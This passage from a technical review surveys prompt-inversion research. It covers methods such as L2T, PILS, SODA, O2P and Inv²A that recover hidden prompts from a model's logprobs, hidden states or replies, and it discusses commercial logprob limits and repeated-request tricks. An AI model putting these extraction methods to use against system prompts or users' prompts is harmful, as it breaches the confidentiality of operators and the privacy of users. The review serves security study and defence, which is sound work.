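| Nazir and colleagues, row "L2T" | 51.7 | 70.9 | 17.0% (± 2.7) |
| Morris and colleagues, main result; row "L2T++" in Nazir and colleagues | 58.3 | 75.8 | 23.4% (± 2.7) |
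| Zhang and colleagues | 53.4 | 75.7 | 26.6% (± 1.4) |

The rates of 17.0% and 23.4% belong to two variants of the inverter. Nazir and colleagues list both, and describe L2T++ as the variant that Morris and colleagues optimised for Llama 2 Chat. In the ICLR 2024 version of the original paper, Morris and colleagues give mean BLEU scores of 59 for the base model and 52 for the chat model in the text, but 58.3 for the chat model in their table. A score of 52 fits the weaker variant, so the sentence probably dates from before the optimisation. The abstract on the conference website also differs from the one in the paper. It reports 23% exact matches for "LLAMA-7B", while the paper's abstract reports 27% for Llama 2 7B.

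The 26.6% comes from a rerun by Zhang and colleagues, who evaluated L2T on 1,000 test prompts as a baseline for O2P. They found exact-match rates of 26.6% for the chat model and 28.5% for the base model. The chat rate is easy to confuse with the original rate for the base model, which was also 26.6%. Given the standard errors, their results are compatible with the original 23.4% and 26.6%, but 17.0% is probably too low to be explained by chance.

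Whether O2P improves on L2T depends on which of the three L2T figures is used for comparison. O2P recovered 21.1% of the chat model's prompts exactly, which is better than one of those figures and worse than the other two. The choice of L2T variant matters even more for unfamiliar prompts. The weaker variant recovered 2.5% of Alpaca Code prompts and 2.0% of Anthropic HH prompts exactly, compared with 8.2% and 6.6% for L2T++.

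### The same result from an eighth of the numbers

The previous section showed that 4,097 suitable logprobs determine all 32,000 in Llama 2 7B, so an inverter should do as well with the smaller set as with the full one. Nazir and colleagues tested this with a version of PILS that uses only the first generation step. They computed the logprob differences for 4,196 randomly chosen tokens. An adapter, a small network with one hidden layer, converted these into a single input vector for T5-base, where L2T used 42 pseudo-words. The team trained the inverter on Instructions-2M for 100 rounds, as Morris and colleagues had done.

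One-step PILS recovered 27.0% of the base model's prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 59.3 and a token F1 of 77.1. All three scores are within a point of L2T's. On the chat model, it recovered 24.3% exactly, with a BLEU of 55.3. PILS prepares the input differently from L2T, so the similar scores are a useful replication. They also support the claim that the other 87% of the logprobs are redundant in practice as well as in theory.

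Nazir and colleagues suggest that their method's input may be slightly easier to use than L2T's because it is a linear transformation of the hidden state, while L2T's is not. The evidence for an advantage is weak. On the base model, the difference in exact match is 0.4 points, and on the chat model, one-step PILS clearly beats only the weaker L2T variant. Like that variant, one-step PILS did poorly on unfamiliar prompts, recovering 3.2% of Alpaca Code and 1.5% of Anthropic HH exactly from the chat model.

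The success of PILS casts doubt on an earlier conclusion by Morris and colleagues. When a projection to a smaller vector failed in their small-scale test, they inferred that it discards significant information. PILS also compresses the distribution into a short vector, so the earlier failure was probably due to the particular projection or its training rather than to compression itself.

Compression also reduces the number of logprobs the method needs from a commercial model. Nazir and colleagues estimate that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, L2T would need all 100,277, while one step of PILS would need about 4,600.

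### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer successes depend on more than a single distribution. Słowikowski and Majewski and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* both report near-perfect recovery, but they use the model's weights and a hidden state for every position of the prompt. SODA also needs the weights, but works from output logits. Skapars and colleagues tested it on models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters. They report that it recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens with no false positives, and found four times as many exact matches as the strongest earlier method. They also wrote that no existing method could reliably recover inputs from a model's text or logits alone.

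In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) reported recovering prompts from one hidden state of a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The state is 2,048 numbers. Their inverter uses a two-layer network to expand it into 48 pseudo-words and passes these to T5-base, much as L2T does with its 42. They trained the inverter on about 95% of 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, collected from sources including instructions, conversations, and medical and legal texts.

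On 1,024 test prompts, the recovered and original prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, and 88.7% of the recoveries contained the right keyword. This test was much narrower than L2T's, so the high keyword rate can't be compared directly with L2T's results. Every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, such as "pregnancy" or "influenza", and nothing else. The hidden state came from the step after "hello", when the model was about to produce the keyword, so multiplying the state by the output matrix would normally rank the keyword first without any inverter. The keyword rate is therefore little evidence of how well the other words of a prompt survive.

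The only measure for those other words is cosine similarity, on which failed recoveries in other experiments scored 62 to 75 out of 100. The researchers deliberately kept the test prompts' wording out of the training data, and all four recoveries they print rephrase the instruction. One asks the model to echo the phrase "hello pregnancy" verbatim. Another has the wrong keyword, "sleep" instead of "sadness". Some errors may have arisen because Alhalawani and colleagues gave the inverter an estimate of the hidden state rather than its exact values. Even so, their inverter usually identified a request to repeat a short phrase, in wording absent from its training data, using a single vector from a model released after L2T.

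The best evidence on recovering exact wording still comes from the experiments on Llama 2 7B. Inverters without access to the model's weights exactly recovered 17% to 29% of familiar prompts from one distribution. Morris and colleagues found that larger inverters did better, so these rates are not an upper limit.

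## How much is lost when only the top probabilities are visible?

L2T and one-step PILS both read thousands of probabilities, while commercial interfaces typically return 20 or fewer for each token. Morris and colleagues found that L2T recovered almost nothing from the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and lost nearly half its BLEU score even with the top 1,000. Skapars and colleagues found that their search method, SODA, recovered 91.8% of prompts exactly from the top 100 logits of a single step. Most of this gap is probably because SODA uses the target model's weights and was tested here on prompts of at most three tokens.

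### What a shortened list leaves open

In the France example from the first section, an interface that returns the two likeliest words would give "Paris" 0.930 and "Versailles" 0.020 for the question about the capital. The observer can work out that all other words share the remaining 0.050 and that none of them exceeds 0.020, but not how the 0.050 is divided. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) uses the term "identified set" for all the distributions that fit such a list. If the interface returns true probabilities, the probability of any group of words can differ between two distributions in this set by at most the hidden total, here 0.050.

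That uncertainty is small for someone predicting the model's text, but it can matter more to someone trying to recover the prompt. When the top two words are visible, the questions are easy to tell apart because the other list has "Marseille" in second place. When only the top word is visible, the only difference left is between 0.930 and 0.900. Someone who can run the model on both questions can still see which one gives 0.930. Someone who can't has to rely on experience, and a slightly higher probability for "Paris" implies very little about the question.

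### L2T with part of the distribution

Morris and colleagues trained and tested a separate inverter for each number of visible probabilities. It received the top k, with all other entries set to the minimum. They did this in their smaller setting, with prompts of up to 16 tokens:

| Visible probabilities | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
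| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| All | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The inverter's BLEU score fell by 44% when only the probabilities of the top 1,000 tokens were visible, even though those tokens held 98% of the total probability on average.

The scores for one and ten probabilities are identical, and close to the BLEU of 4.1 from the failed projection design in the previous section. An inverter would probably score about this much if it ignored its input and wrote a typical prompt. Still, it is odd that ten likely words helped no more than one. The words that most often follow an instruction may be too generic to help, or the inverter may have seen the more informative ones too rarely in training to learn which prompts they follow.

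It is unclear which model the researchers targeted. The scores and standard errors in the last row match those for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 in another test from the same paper. But the caption gives the full number of probabilities as 32,000, the stated size of Llama 2's vocabulary, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Two different models are very unlikely to produce four identical figures, so the last row is almost certainly from GPT-2. The simplest explanation is that the other rows are too and the caption is wrong. Morris and colleagues may instead have used Llama 2 for the shortened lists and taken the score for the full set of probabilities from the GPT-2 run.

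How to interpret the row for 1,000 depends on whether the model was this GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B. D + 1 suitable logprobs determine the rest, where D is the length of the hidden state. The top 1,000 should therefore normally be enough for GPT-2, where D is 768, but would be far too few for Llama 2 7B, where D is 4,096. The top 10,000 are more than enough for either model, yet BLEU was still almost 8 points below the full score. Missing information can't explain this part of the loss, except for what rounding destroys.

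PILS did as well as L2T with only 4,196 of Llama 2's 32,000 logprobs, probably because it always uses the same tokens. The equations relating its input to the hidden state are then the same for every prompt, so the inverter can learn them once. A top-1,000 list contains different tokens each time, such as French cities after one prompt and perhaps cooking ingredients after another. To use such a list fully, an inverter would have to learn how every token in the vocabulary relates to the hidden state, then combine a new selection of those relationships for each prompt. This explanation is an inference that neither group tested.

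### Removing values and changing the temperature

In another experiment, Morris and colleagues kept only the k largest, k smallest or k random entries of the distribution and replaced the rest with the mean value. The largest entries were the most useful to the inverter, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than random ones. Recovery was generally poor unless almost the whole distribution was kept.

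Morris and colleagues also tested three settings that a provider might use to protect prompts, this time on base Llama 2 7B. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The inverter needed almost the entire distribution in both cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the tail, the long list of unlikely tokens, contains significant information. Temperature, the third setting, makes the distribution more concentrated or more even without removing any tokens. The inverter did best at a temperature of 1, and its scores fell when the temperature was higher or lower.

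The temperature result casts doubt on whether these tests measure information. In the three-token example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 halves the logits to 2.5, 1 and 0.5, which changes the probabilities from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Anyone who knows the temperature can undo this by doubling the differences between the logprobs, so changing the temperature destroys no information unless rounding erases small differences. The inverter still did worse when the temperature changed, apparently because it had been trained on distributions at a temperature of 1.

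The same objection applies to the test with random entries. PILS did well with a random selection because its inverter had trained on that selection. An inverter trained only on complete distributions will do badly when most of the values are identical. The tests show that shortening or distorting the distribution protects prompts from an inverter trained on the original output, but they can't show how well it protects them from someone who trains a new inverter on the altered output. For shortened lists, the retraining test above is better evidence.

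### How SODA searches for a prompt

SODA improves a guess in small steps, using a gradient to find which small change would help. But tokens are discrete, so "capital" can't be changed into "river" gradually. SODA therefore represents each position of the prompt as a list of weights that add up to 1, with one weight for every token in the vocabulary. For an ordinary token, one weight is 1 and all others are 0, which is called a "one-hot" list. Other lists represent blends, such as 70% "capital" and 30% "river", which the model can process as a weighted average of the two tokens' vectors.

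For each position $i$, SODA stores a list of free numbers $z_i$ and turns them into weights with a softmax at a low temperature $\tau$, which is 0.05 for the small model in the main experiments:

$$\hat h_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/\tau)$$

The search then runs as follows:

1. Set all the free numbers to zero, so that every position is an equal blend of all tokens.
2. Run the model on the blend and calculate the loss, a measure of how far its output is from the observed one.
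3. Calculate how the loss would change with each free number, and take a step that lowers it. The step follows Adam, a standard method that smooths the gradients over time.
4. Multiply all the free numbers by 0.9, which pulls them back towards zero.
5. Take the token with the largest weight at each position and run the model on this real prompt. Stop if the loss is practically zero.
6. Otherwise repeat from step 2. Clear Adam's running averages every 50 steps, and start again from random numbers every 1,500 steps.

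The share of exact matches on random prompts of one to ten tokens fell from 79.5% to 20.0% without the pull towards zero, and to 44.2% without the resets.

The loss depends on what the observer can see. Let $x$ be the true prompt, $x'$ the guess, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ the tokens of the reply. If the observer has only text, the loss is

$$\Phi_{\text{text}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max_a p(a\mid x'y_{<i})-p(y_i\mid x'y_{<i})\Big]$$

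where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. Each term is zero if the guess makes the observed token the likeliest one, so this version assumes greedy text. With access to logits, the loss adds up a distance $d$ between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\Phi_{\text{logit}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(p(\cdot\mid x'y_{<i}),\,p(\cdot\mid xy_{<i})\big)$$

Suppose the hidden prompt is the question about France's capital, the observed reply is "Paris", and the guess is the question about inhabitants. The text loss is zero because "Paris" is the most likely word after both questions, so SODA would stop at the wrong prompt. If the probability of "Paris" is also visible, the loss stays above zero because that probability differs between the two questions (0.930 versus 0.900), and the search continues.

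### SODA with fewer logits and more output

For their comparison of access levels, Skapars and colleagues used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple children's stories. The prompts were 3,000 random strings of one to three tokens, and SODA had 1,000 steps for each. These are some of the exact-match rates, in percent:

| Visible for each output token | 1 output token | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
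| Text only | 0.7 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 logit | 1.6 | 11.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 2 | 4.4 | 27.3 | 62.8 | 80.4 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

For a single output token, the top 100 logits, or 0.2% of the vocabulary, did almost as well as the full list, even though they supply only 100 of the 768 equations needed to calculate this model's hidden state. A longer reply can partly make up for a shorter list. With 100 output tokens, the exact-match rate was 16.7% using text and 69.0% using one logit per token.

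With the total number of visible logits fixed at 100, however, seeing more logits per step worked better than seeing more steps. One hundred logits from one step gave 91.8% exact matches, ten logits from each of ten steps gave 86.2%, and one logit from each of 100 steps gave 69.0%.

The bottom row falls from 99.9% to 94.1% as the output gets longer. Longer output can't remove information about the prompt, so the search must have become harder. All the scores in the table therefore reflect the difficulty of the search as well as the content of the output. SODA also never reached its first random restart, which comes after 1,500 steps, so each prompt got only one attempt.

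False matches help to separate the two. Skapars and colleagues found that with one output token and no logits, 98.2% of the prompts SODA accepted as solutions were wrong. Given the exact-match rate of 0.7%, this implies that in about 40% of cases SODA found a prompt that produces the observed token, but almost never the right one, so the output was ambiguous. With the top logit, 78.6% of the accepted prompts were wrong, and with the top two or more, none were.

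With two logits from a single step, SODA found the right prompt in 4.4% of cases and no matching prompt in the other 95.6%. If many wrong prompts fitted those two logits, the search should have found some of them. Two precise logits therefore seem to be enough to identify nearly any prompt this short, though SODA could rarely find it. However, the 4.4% amounts to only about 130 prompts, too few to rule out an occasional false match.

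Counting bits makes this plausible. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 carry at most 47 bits. The identity of one top token and a 32-bit logit together carry at most 48 bits, which is barely enough, while two such pairs carry about 95.

### Why the two results differ

L2T got nothing from the top ten tokens, but lack of room for the prompt's information is unlikely to be the main reason. By the same kind of count, the ten most likely tokens with 16-bit probabilities can hold about 310 bits, and a 16-token prompt carries about 250, though both figures are upper limits.

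Access to the weights is a better explanation. SODA can run the model on any guess, so it can check the guess precisely against even a single logit, whether or not that number has any recognisable connection with the prompt's meaning. L2T never runs the target model and can only use relationships that recur across its training examples. An inverter can learn from those examples that a raised probability for "Marseille" suggests a question about French cities, but not which new prompt would give "Paris" a probability of 0.9302 and which would give it 0.9304.

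This fits another result from Morris and colleagues, in which storing the probabilities at 32 bits instead of 16 raised BLEU only from 38.5 to 39.7, within the margin of error. L2T apparently made little use of the later digits, which matter most to a search that has only one or two logits. It may need so many probabilities because it gets only a little general information from each one. If so, L2T's reliance on the tail doesn't mean that the tail contains information that the top probabilities lack.

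A trained inverter also did much worse than SODA when both had the full distribution. Skapars and colleagues report that the inverter exactly recovered 3.9% of random prompts of up to ten tokens, while SODA recovered 79.5%, each using one next-token distribution from TinyStories-33M.

The other major difference is the length of the prompts. SODA's success rate depends strongly on it, even with all the logits and up to 100,000 steps:

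| Target model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

The 91.8% from the top 100 logits therefore can't be expected to hold for a prompt of ordinary length. SODA recovered 95.7% of one- to ten-token excerpts from children's stories but only 79.5% of random strings, so using random tokens did not make the test easier. SODA also needs the prompt's length in advance, or it must repeat the search for each possible length.

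The role of the weights and prompt length is still an inference, because the two tests also differ in target model, prompt type and measure of success. Neither group tested a trained inverter with shortened lists on three-token prompts, or SODA with shortened lists on 16-token prompts. Those experiments would show how much each difference contributes.

### What commercial interfaces return in 2026

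OpenAI has raised its limit since Morris and colleagues' work. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five likely tokens per position. In November 2026, *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's newer interface, allowed up to 20 but noted that the interface may return fewer. The reference pages of LangChain, a software library for connecting programs to language models, give a range of 1 to 20 for Google's models.

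Not every model supports the option. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that supported settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs. They also report that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned some logprobs with reasoning switched off, but that requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed.

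In the widest survey, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests to 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight and the others 20. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

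Twenty probabilities per token would be almost useless to L2T, judging by its BLEU of 4.6 with ten and 8.0 with 100. They would be useful to SODA, which recovered 86.2% of its very short prompts from the top ten logits of each of ten output tokens, and 94.9% from the top 25. But SODA needs the weights, which OpenAI and Google don't release for their main commercial models. The open-weight models in the survey are more realistic targets, because anyone can download their weights and buy access to logprobs from a provider. But many of them are much larger than the largest model on which Skapars and colleagues tested SODA, which had 3 billion parameters.

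Commercial logprobs are also less exact than those in the experiments. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the returned values fluctuated around an average. Other users' requests in the same batch and the hardware that runs the model can both affect the calculation. This noise should have little effect on a trained inverter, which hardly uses the last digits. It could be a serious problem for SODA, which accepts a prompt only when the loss is practically zero. An observer who can repeat the request could average out some of the noise.

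Repeated requests can also reveal probabilities that an interface doesn't return. Morris and colleagues showed this on a simulated service that returned only the most likely token but let users adjust the scores of individual tokens. By comparing the answers to many requests with slightly different adjustments, they rebuilt useful parts of the distribution with fewer requests than random sampling would have needed. Recovering the full distribution takes a separate series of requests for every token in the vocabulary. Nazir and colleagues also rely on being able to recover hidden probabilities through repeated requests for PILS.

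The hidden prompt has to stay the same throughout, so this works for system prompts but not for a prompt that a user sends once. The service must also let users adjust individual scores, an option that OpenAI's reference page for its newer interface doesn't list.

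## How much can be read back from generated text alone?

Many services return text without probabilities. To test how much of a prompt can be recovered from a reply, Morris and colleagues sampled outputs from Llama 2 7B Chat and trained T5-base, the model behind L2T, to predict the prompt from an output. On Instructions-2M, this "sample inverter" had a BLEU of 25.6 and a token F1 of 65.1 but recovered no prompts exactly. L2T recovered 23.4% of prompts exactly from a single next-token distribution of the same model, with a BLEU of 58.3.

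The researchers had expected text to reveal less about a prompt than distributions do. From the reply "Bogota", in their example, a reader can guess that the user asked about the capital of Colombia, but not how they phrased the question. The researchers concluded that they could extract more usable information from a distribution than from text, and that the only foolproof way to protect a prompt is to return text alone and set the temperature to zero. Later experiments have weakened both claims. Skapars and colleagues, for example, used SODA to recover 16.7% of prompts of up to three tokens from text generated at temperature zero, although they needed the model's weights.

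### Sixty-four replies instead of one

O2P, the inverter from Zhang and colleagues, reads many replies to the same prompt:

1. The target model produces 64 replies at a temperature of 1.5. Each stops after 32 tokens for base Llama 2 7B and after 64 for the chat version.
2. The encoder of T5-base reads each reply separately and turns it into a list of vectors.
3. The program joins the 64 lists end to end.
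4. The decoder reads the joined list and writes the prompt, always choosing the likeliest token.

With $y_1,\dots,y_{64}$ for the replies and $\oplus$ for joining, the decoder's input is

$$h = \mathrm{Enc}(y_1) \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_2) \oplus \dots \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_{64})$$

Encoding the replies separately saves memory. An encoder relates every token to every other token in its input, so encoding 64 replies of 64 tokens together involves 4,096 tokens and 16.8 million pairs. Encoding them separately involves only 262,144 pairs. The decoder can still compare the replies because it receives them all at once. But the standard version, which encodes the replies separately, recovered 21.1% of the chat model's prompts exactly, compared with 25.0% for a version that encoded them together.

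Zhang and colleagues compared the standard version with their own rerun of L2T on 1,000 prompts from Instructions-2M:

| Target model | Inverter | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | L2T | 53.4 | 75.7 | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | O2P | 56.8 | 79.5 | 21.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | L2T | 55.6 | 77.3 | 28.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | O2P | 67.7 | 83.8 | 41.0% |

On the base model, 64 short texts gave clearly better recoveries than one full distribution. On the chat model, O2P got more words right than L2T but recovered fewer complete prompts. O2P also needed less training, with three passes through 30,000 prompts, while L2T had used 100 passes through over two million. The difference in the amount of data is smaller than the difference in the number of prompts, because O2P used 64 replies to each prompt, or 1.92 million texts in total.

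Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for O2P's success. The more convincing one is that a pretrained language model is easier to adapt to text than to lists of probabilities. In a small test that supports this, they gave a general-purpose model two worked examples of outputs and prompts, with no further training. Its guesses at the chat model's prompts had a BLEU of 25.9, equal to that of the trained sample inverter of 2023. When Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked examples with probabilities instead of text, its BLEU was only 6.1. The other explanation is that enough replies contain more information than the distribution, which is impossible in exact arithmetic because a single distribution already determines the prompt.

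### What each extra reply adds

The inverter for the chat model also works with more or fewer than 64 replies. With two, its cosine similarity already exceeded L2T's 93.5, but this is weak evidence because cosine similarity is a lenient measure. It needed 32 replies to beat L2T on BLEU. Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7 and slightly lowered cosine similarity. The extra replies may have added little information, but the inverter was also trained only on sets of 64 and may not have learned to use more.

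The three replies to the coal question in the first section show how additional replies can help an inverter. From the first, it can infer with fair confidence that the topic is nonrenewable resources. Only the second refers to "the options given", which reveals that the prompt contained a list. The mistaken label "(D)" in the third also points to a multiple-choice question. None of the three mentions the other two options, solar and wind energy, so an inverter would have to guess them or use another reply that explains why they are wrong.

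A higher temperature makes such informative variations more common. In the France example from the first section, "Marseille" is 0.067 times as likely as "Paris" after the question about inhabitants. Dividing the logits by 1.5 changes this ratio to

$$0.067^{1/1.5} \approx 0.16$$

For every 100 replies that begin with "Paris", the expected number that begin with "Marseille" therefore rises from about 7 to 16. After the question about the capital, it rises from 0.6 to 3.5. The difference between the two questions falls from tenfold to about fivefold, but an observer with only 64 replies is more likely to see "Marseille" at least once.

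When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1, O2P's BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0. Ye and colleagues, who gave O2P a single reply, found no such benefit from a higher temperature. Its BLEU was 29.6 at 0.5, 29.1 at 1 and 24.5 at 2. This makes sense, because the random variation that a higher temperature adds to one reply is just noise if the inverter has no other replies to compare it with.

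### Unfamiliar prompts and other models

O2P's scores fell sharply on user prompts from other collections. On ShareGPT, BLEU was 2.5 and token F1 was 29.5. On Unnatural Instructions, a set of prompts that an OpenAI model wrote from a few examples, the scores were 4.4 and 36.0. There were almost no exact matches on either set. Both collections are among the sources of Instructions-2M, so they weren't entirely new to the inverter. But Instructions-2M is 78% LaMini, so a random sample of 30,000 of its prompts would include few from either collection.

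Some of this loss came from what the inverter had learned about which prompts are likely. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on a few dozen prompts from each collection (the paper gives both 50 and 100 as the number). BLEU on Unnatural Instructions then rose to 29.5. Fine-tuning the inverter doesn't change the target model's replies, so they must already have contained much information that the inverter hadn't used. On ShareGPT, BLEU reached only 7.5. Real users' prompts vary more, and a few dozen examples are probably too few for an inverter to learn which ones are likely.

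The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the original and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. They write that O2P succeeds on new collections more than 75% of the time by this measure, but the figures for these two collections before fine-tuning were 44% and 63%.

An inverter that takes text as input can be used on any model's replies, which is a practical advantage over one that takes probabilities. L2T's input has one entry per vocabulary token, so it doesn't fit a model with a different vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues applied the O2P inverter for Llama 2 7B Chat to GPT-3.5 without retraining, and it recovered 9.0% of the Instructions-2M test prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 33.4. On Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2B it recovered 7.0% and 6.1%. For the prompt "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", it returned "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea?" from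 GPT-3.5's replies and a meaningless multiple-choice question with Poseidon as the first option from Gemma's.

### One reply and 15,000 prompts

Someone who comes across a single published reply can't collect 63 more. Ye and colleagues tested this case in 2025 with eight collections of instructions, using 15,000 prompts from each for training and 500 for testing. They trained O2P on single replies of up to 256 tokens and L2T on single distributions. They also introduced Inv²A, an inverter that reads one reply but needs the target model's weights. One collection, ArXiv Math, affects the averages so much that the table also gives the averages of the other seven:

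| Inverter | BLEU, all eight | BLEU without ArXiv Math | Exact match, all eight | Exact match without ArXiv Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 21.5 | 15.5 | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o with four worked examples | 26.8 | 19.9 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| O2P | 35.3 | 28.6 | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Inv²A | 41.8 | 35.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% |

L2T had less than 1% of its original training data and a quarter of the passes. With so little data, one reply gave better results than one full distribution, the reverse of what Morris and colleagues had found. T5 can already process English, but it has to learn from scratch what 32,000 logprobs imply about a prompt. The 2023 conclusion about usable information therefore holds only for an inverter trained on a lot of data.

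Inv²A's lead in exact matches comes mostly from ArXiv Math, where it recovered 44% of prompts exactly and O2P recovered none. Ye and colleagues print two prompts, probably from this collection, that start with the same sentence about an AI assistant with expertise in maths. A fixed opening would explain why even L2T had a BLEU of 63.5 there. O2P's lack of exact matches is odd, given its BLEU of 82.6 and token F1 of 93.3. It may have made the same small error in every prompt, such as leaving out a character that T5 can't produce. On the other seven collections, Inv²A's lead in exact matches is only one percentage point, though its BLEU is still 7 points higher.

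Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on each collection before gathering its replies, so that it would follow the prompts more closely. This could have made the prompts easier to recover. But in a transfer test on models without this fine-tuning, the average BLEU scores for Llama 2 13B were almost the same as before, at 40.4 for Inv²A and 35.0 for O2P.

### Using the target model as a decoder

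L2T and O2P use T5 to reconstruct the prompt, while Inv²A uses the target model itself. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that has learned which replies follow from a prompt has also implicitly learned something about which prompts lead to a reply. But simply feeding replies back into a model did not work. In a test with GPT-2, the resulting "prompts" had a BLEU score under 5.

Inv²A therefore adds a small trained component. T5's encoder reads the reply $y$, and a linear layer converts the result into vectors $c$ of the kind that the target model $f$ takes as input. The target model receives its own vectors for the words of the reply, $e(y)$, followed by $c$, and then generates the prompt:

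$$c = \mathrm{Proj}(\mathrm{Enc}(y)), \qquad \hat{x} = f\big(e(y) \oplus c\big)$$

Its weights stay fixed throughout. Training first teaches the encoder to produce similar vectors for different replies to the same prompt, and dissimilar ones for replies to different prompts. Then the encoder and the linear layer learn from pairs of replies and prompts.

Ye and colleagues removed parts of the method in a separate test, in which the complete version had a BLEU of 35.2:

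| Version | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.2 | 6.7% |
| Without the first training phase | 33.9 | 6.4% |
| With Qwen2 as the decoder instead of the target model | 33.4 | 6.6% |
| Without the encoder, but with a fine-tuned decoder | 26.5 | 3.9% |
| Without the reply's own words | 16.5 | 0.2% |

The decoder needs the actual words of the reply, so the encoder's vectors seem to work more like a learned instruction than a summary of the text. Qwen2, another company's model, did almost as well as the target model, which casts doubt on the argument for reusing the target model. This suggests that most of the improvement over O2P comes from having a large pretrained decoder of any kind. If so, an observer would lose little by working without the target model's weights.

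Large general-purpose models also do well on unfamiliar prompts. For Anthropic HH prompts given to Llama 2 13B, O2P scored 12.4 BLEU, Inv²A scored 30.4, and GPT-4o scored 29.6 with just four worked examples. L2T scored about 25 on the same collection using full distributions, although from the smaller 7B models.

### A language model that runs backwards

PTP, the 2026 method from Suhail and colleagues, also needs only one reply, and it uses neither the target model's weights nor a pretrained inverter. Its inverter predicts the previous token instead of the next one. The researchers had Qwen3-0.6B write one 256-token text starting with each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reversed the token order of each text and trained a randomly initialized model with the same architecture to continue the reversed texts. They then fine-tuned it on 400 ShareGPT prompts with Qwen's replies.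 Given a reversed reply, the inverter writes the prompt from its last token to its first.

On 100 other ShareGPT prompts, PTP had a BLEU of 63.1, compared with 40.6 for the best version of O2P. O2P did slightly better on cosine similarity, at 89.4 against 86.1. PTP reproduced many prompts almost perfectly and did much worse on the rest, which helps to explain why it was ahead on BLEU but not on cosine similarity. In one bad case, a question about coordinating prices with competitors became a question about a product "that is double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

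Both scores are far above the 7.5 that Zhang and colleagues reported for O2P on ShareGPT, but much of the difference seems to come from an easier test. Suhail and colleagues chose prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens. A version of O2P trained only on 400 ShareGPT prompts still had a BLEU of 33.5, so these prompts must have been fairly easy to recover. One likely reason is that Qwen's replies often restate the question. Its reply to a question about how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies began with advice to reach out to competitors and gain insights into their pricing strategies. An inverter could copy most of the prompt from that sentence. When the researchers applied the same inverter to replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, its BLEU was only 17.

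### Traces in the text of frontier models

Experiments on commercial models much larger than Qwen3-0.6B have tested whether a single planted item, rather than a whole prompt, can be recovered. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. A reader model then saw two stories, each from a prompt with a different secret word, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. It chose correctly 78% of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for stories by Llama 4, compared with 50% for guessing.

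In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word and succeeded for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6. When the word was "lighthouse", the model wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The reader named only one word in 30 for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret words, and Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15. The secret word can influence the many choices of setting, character and plot in a story, but a stock joke leaves almost no choices. O2P's results at different temperatures show a similar pattern, since replies that hardly vary give an inverter little information about the prompt.

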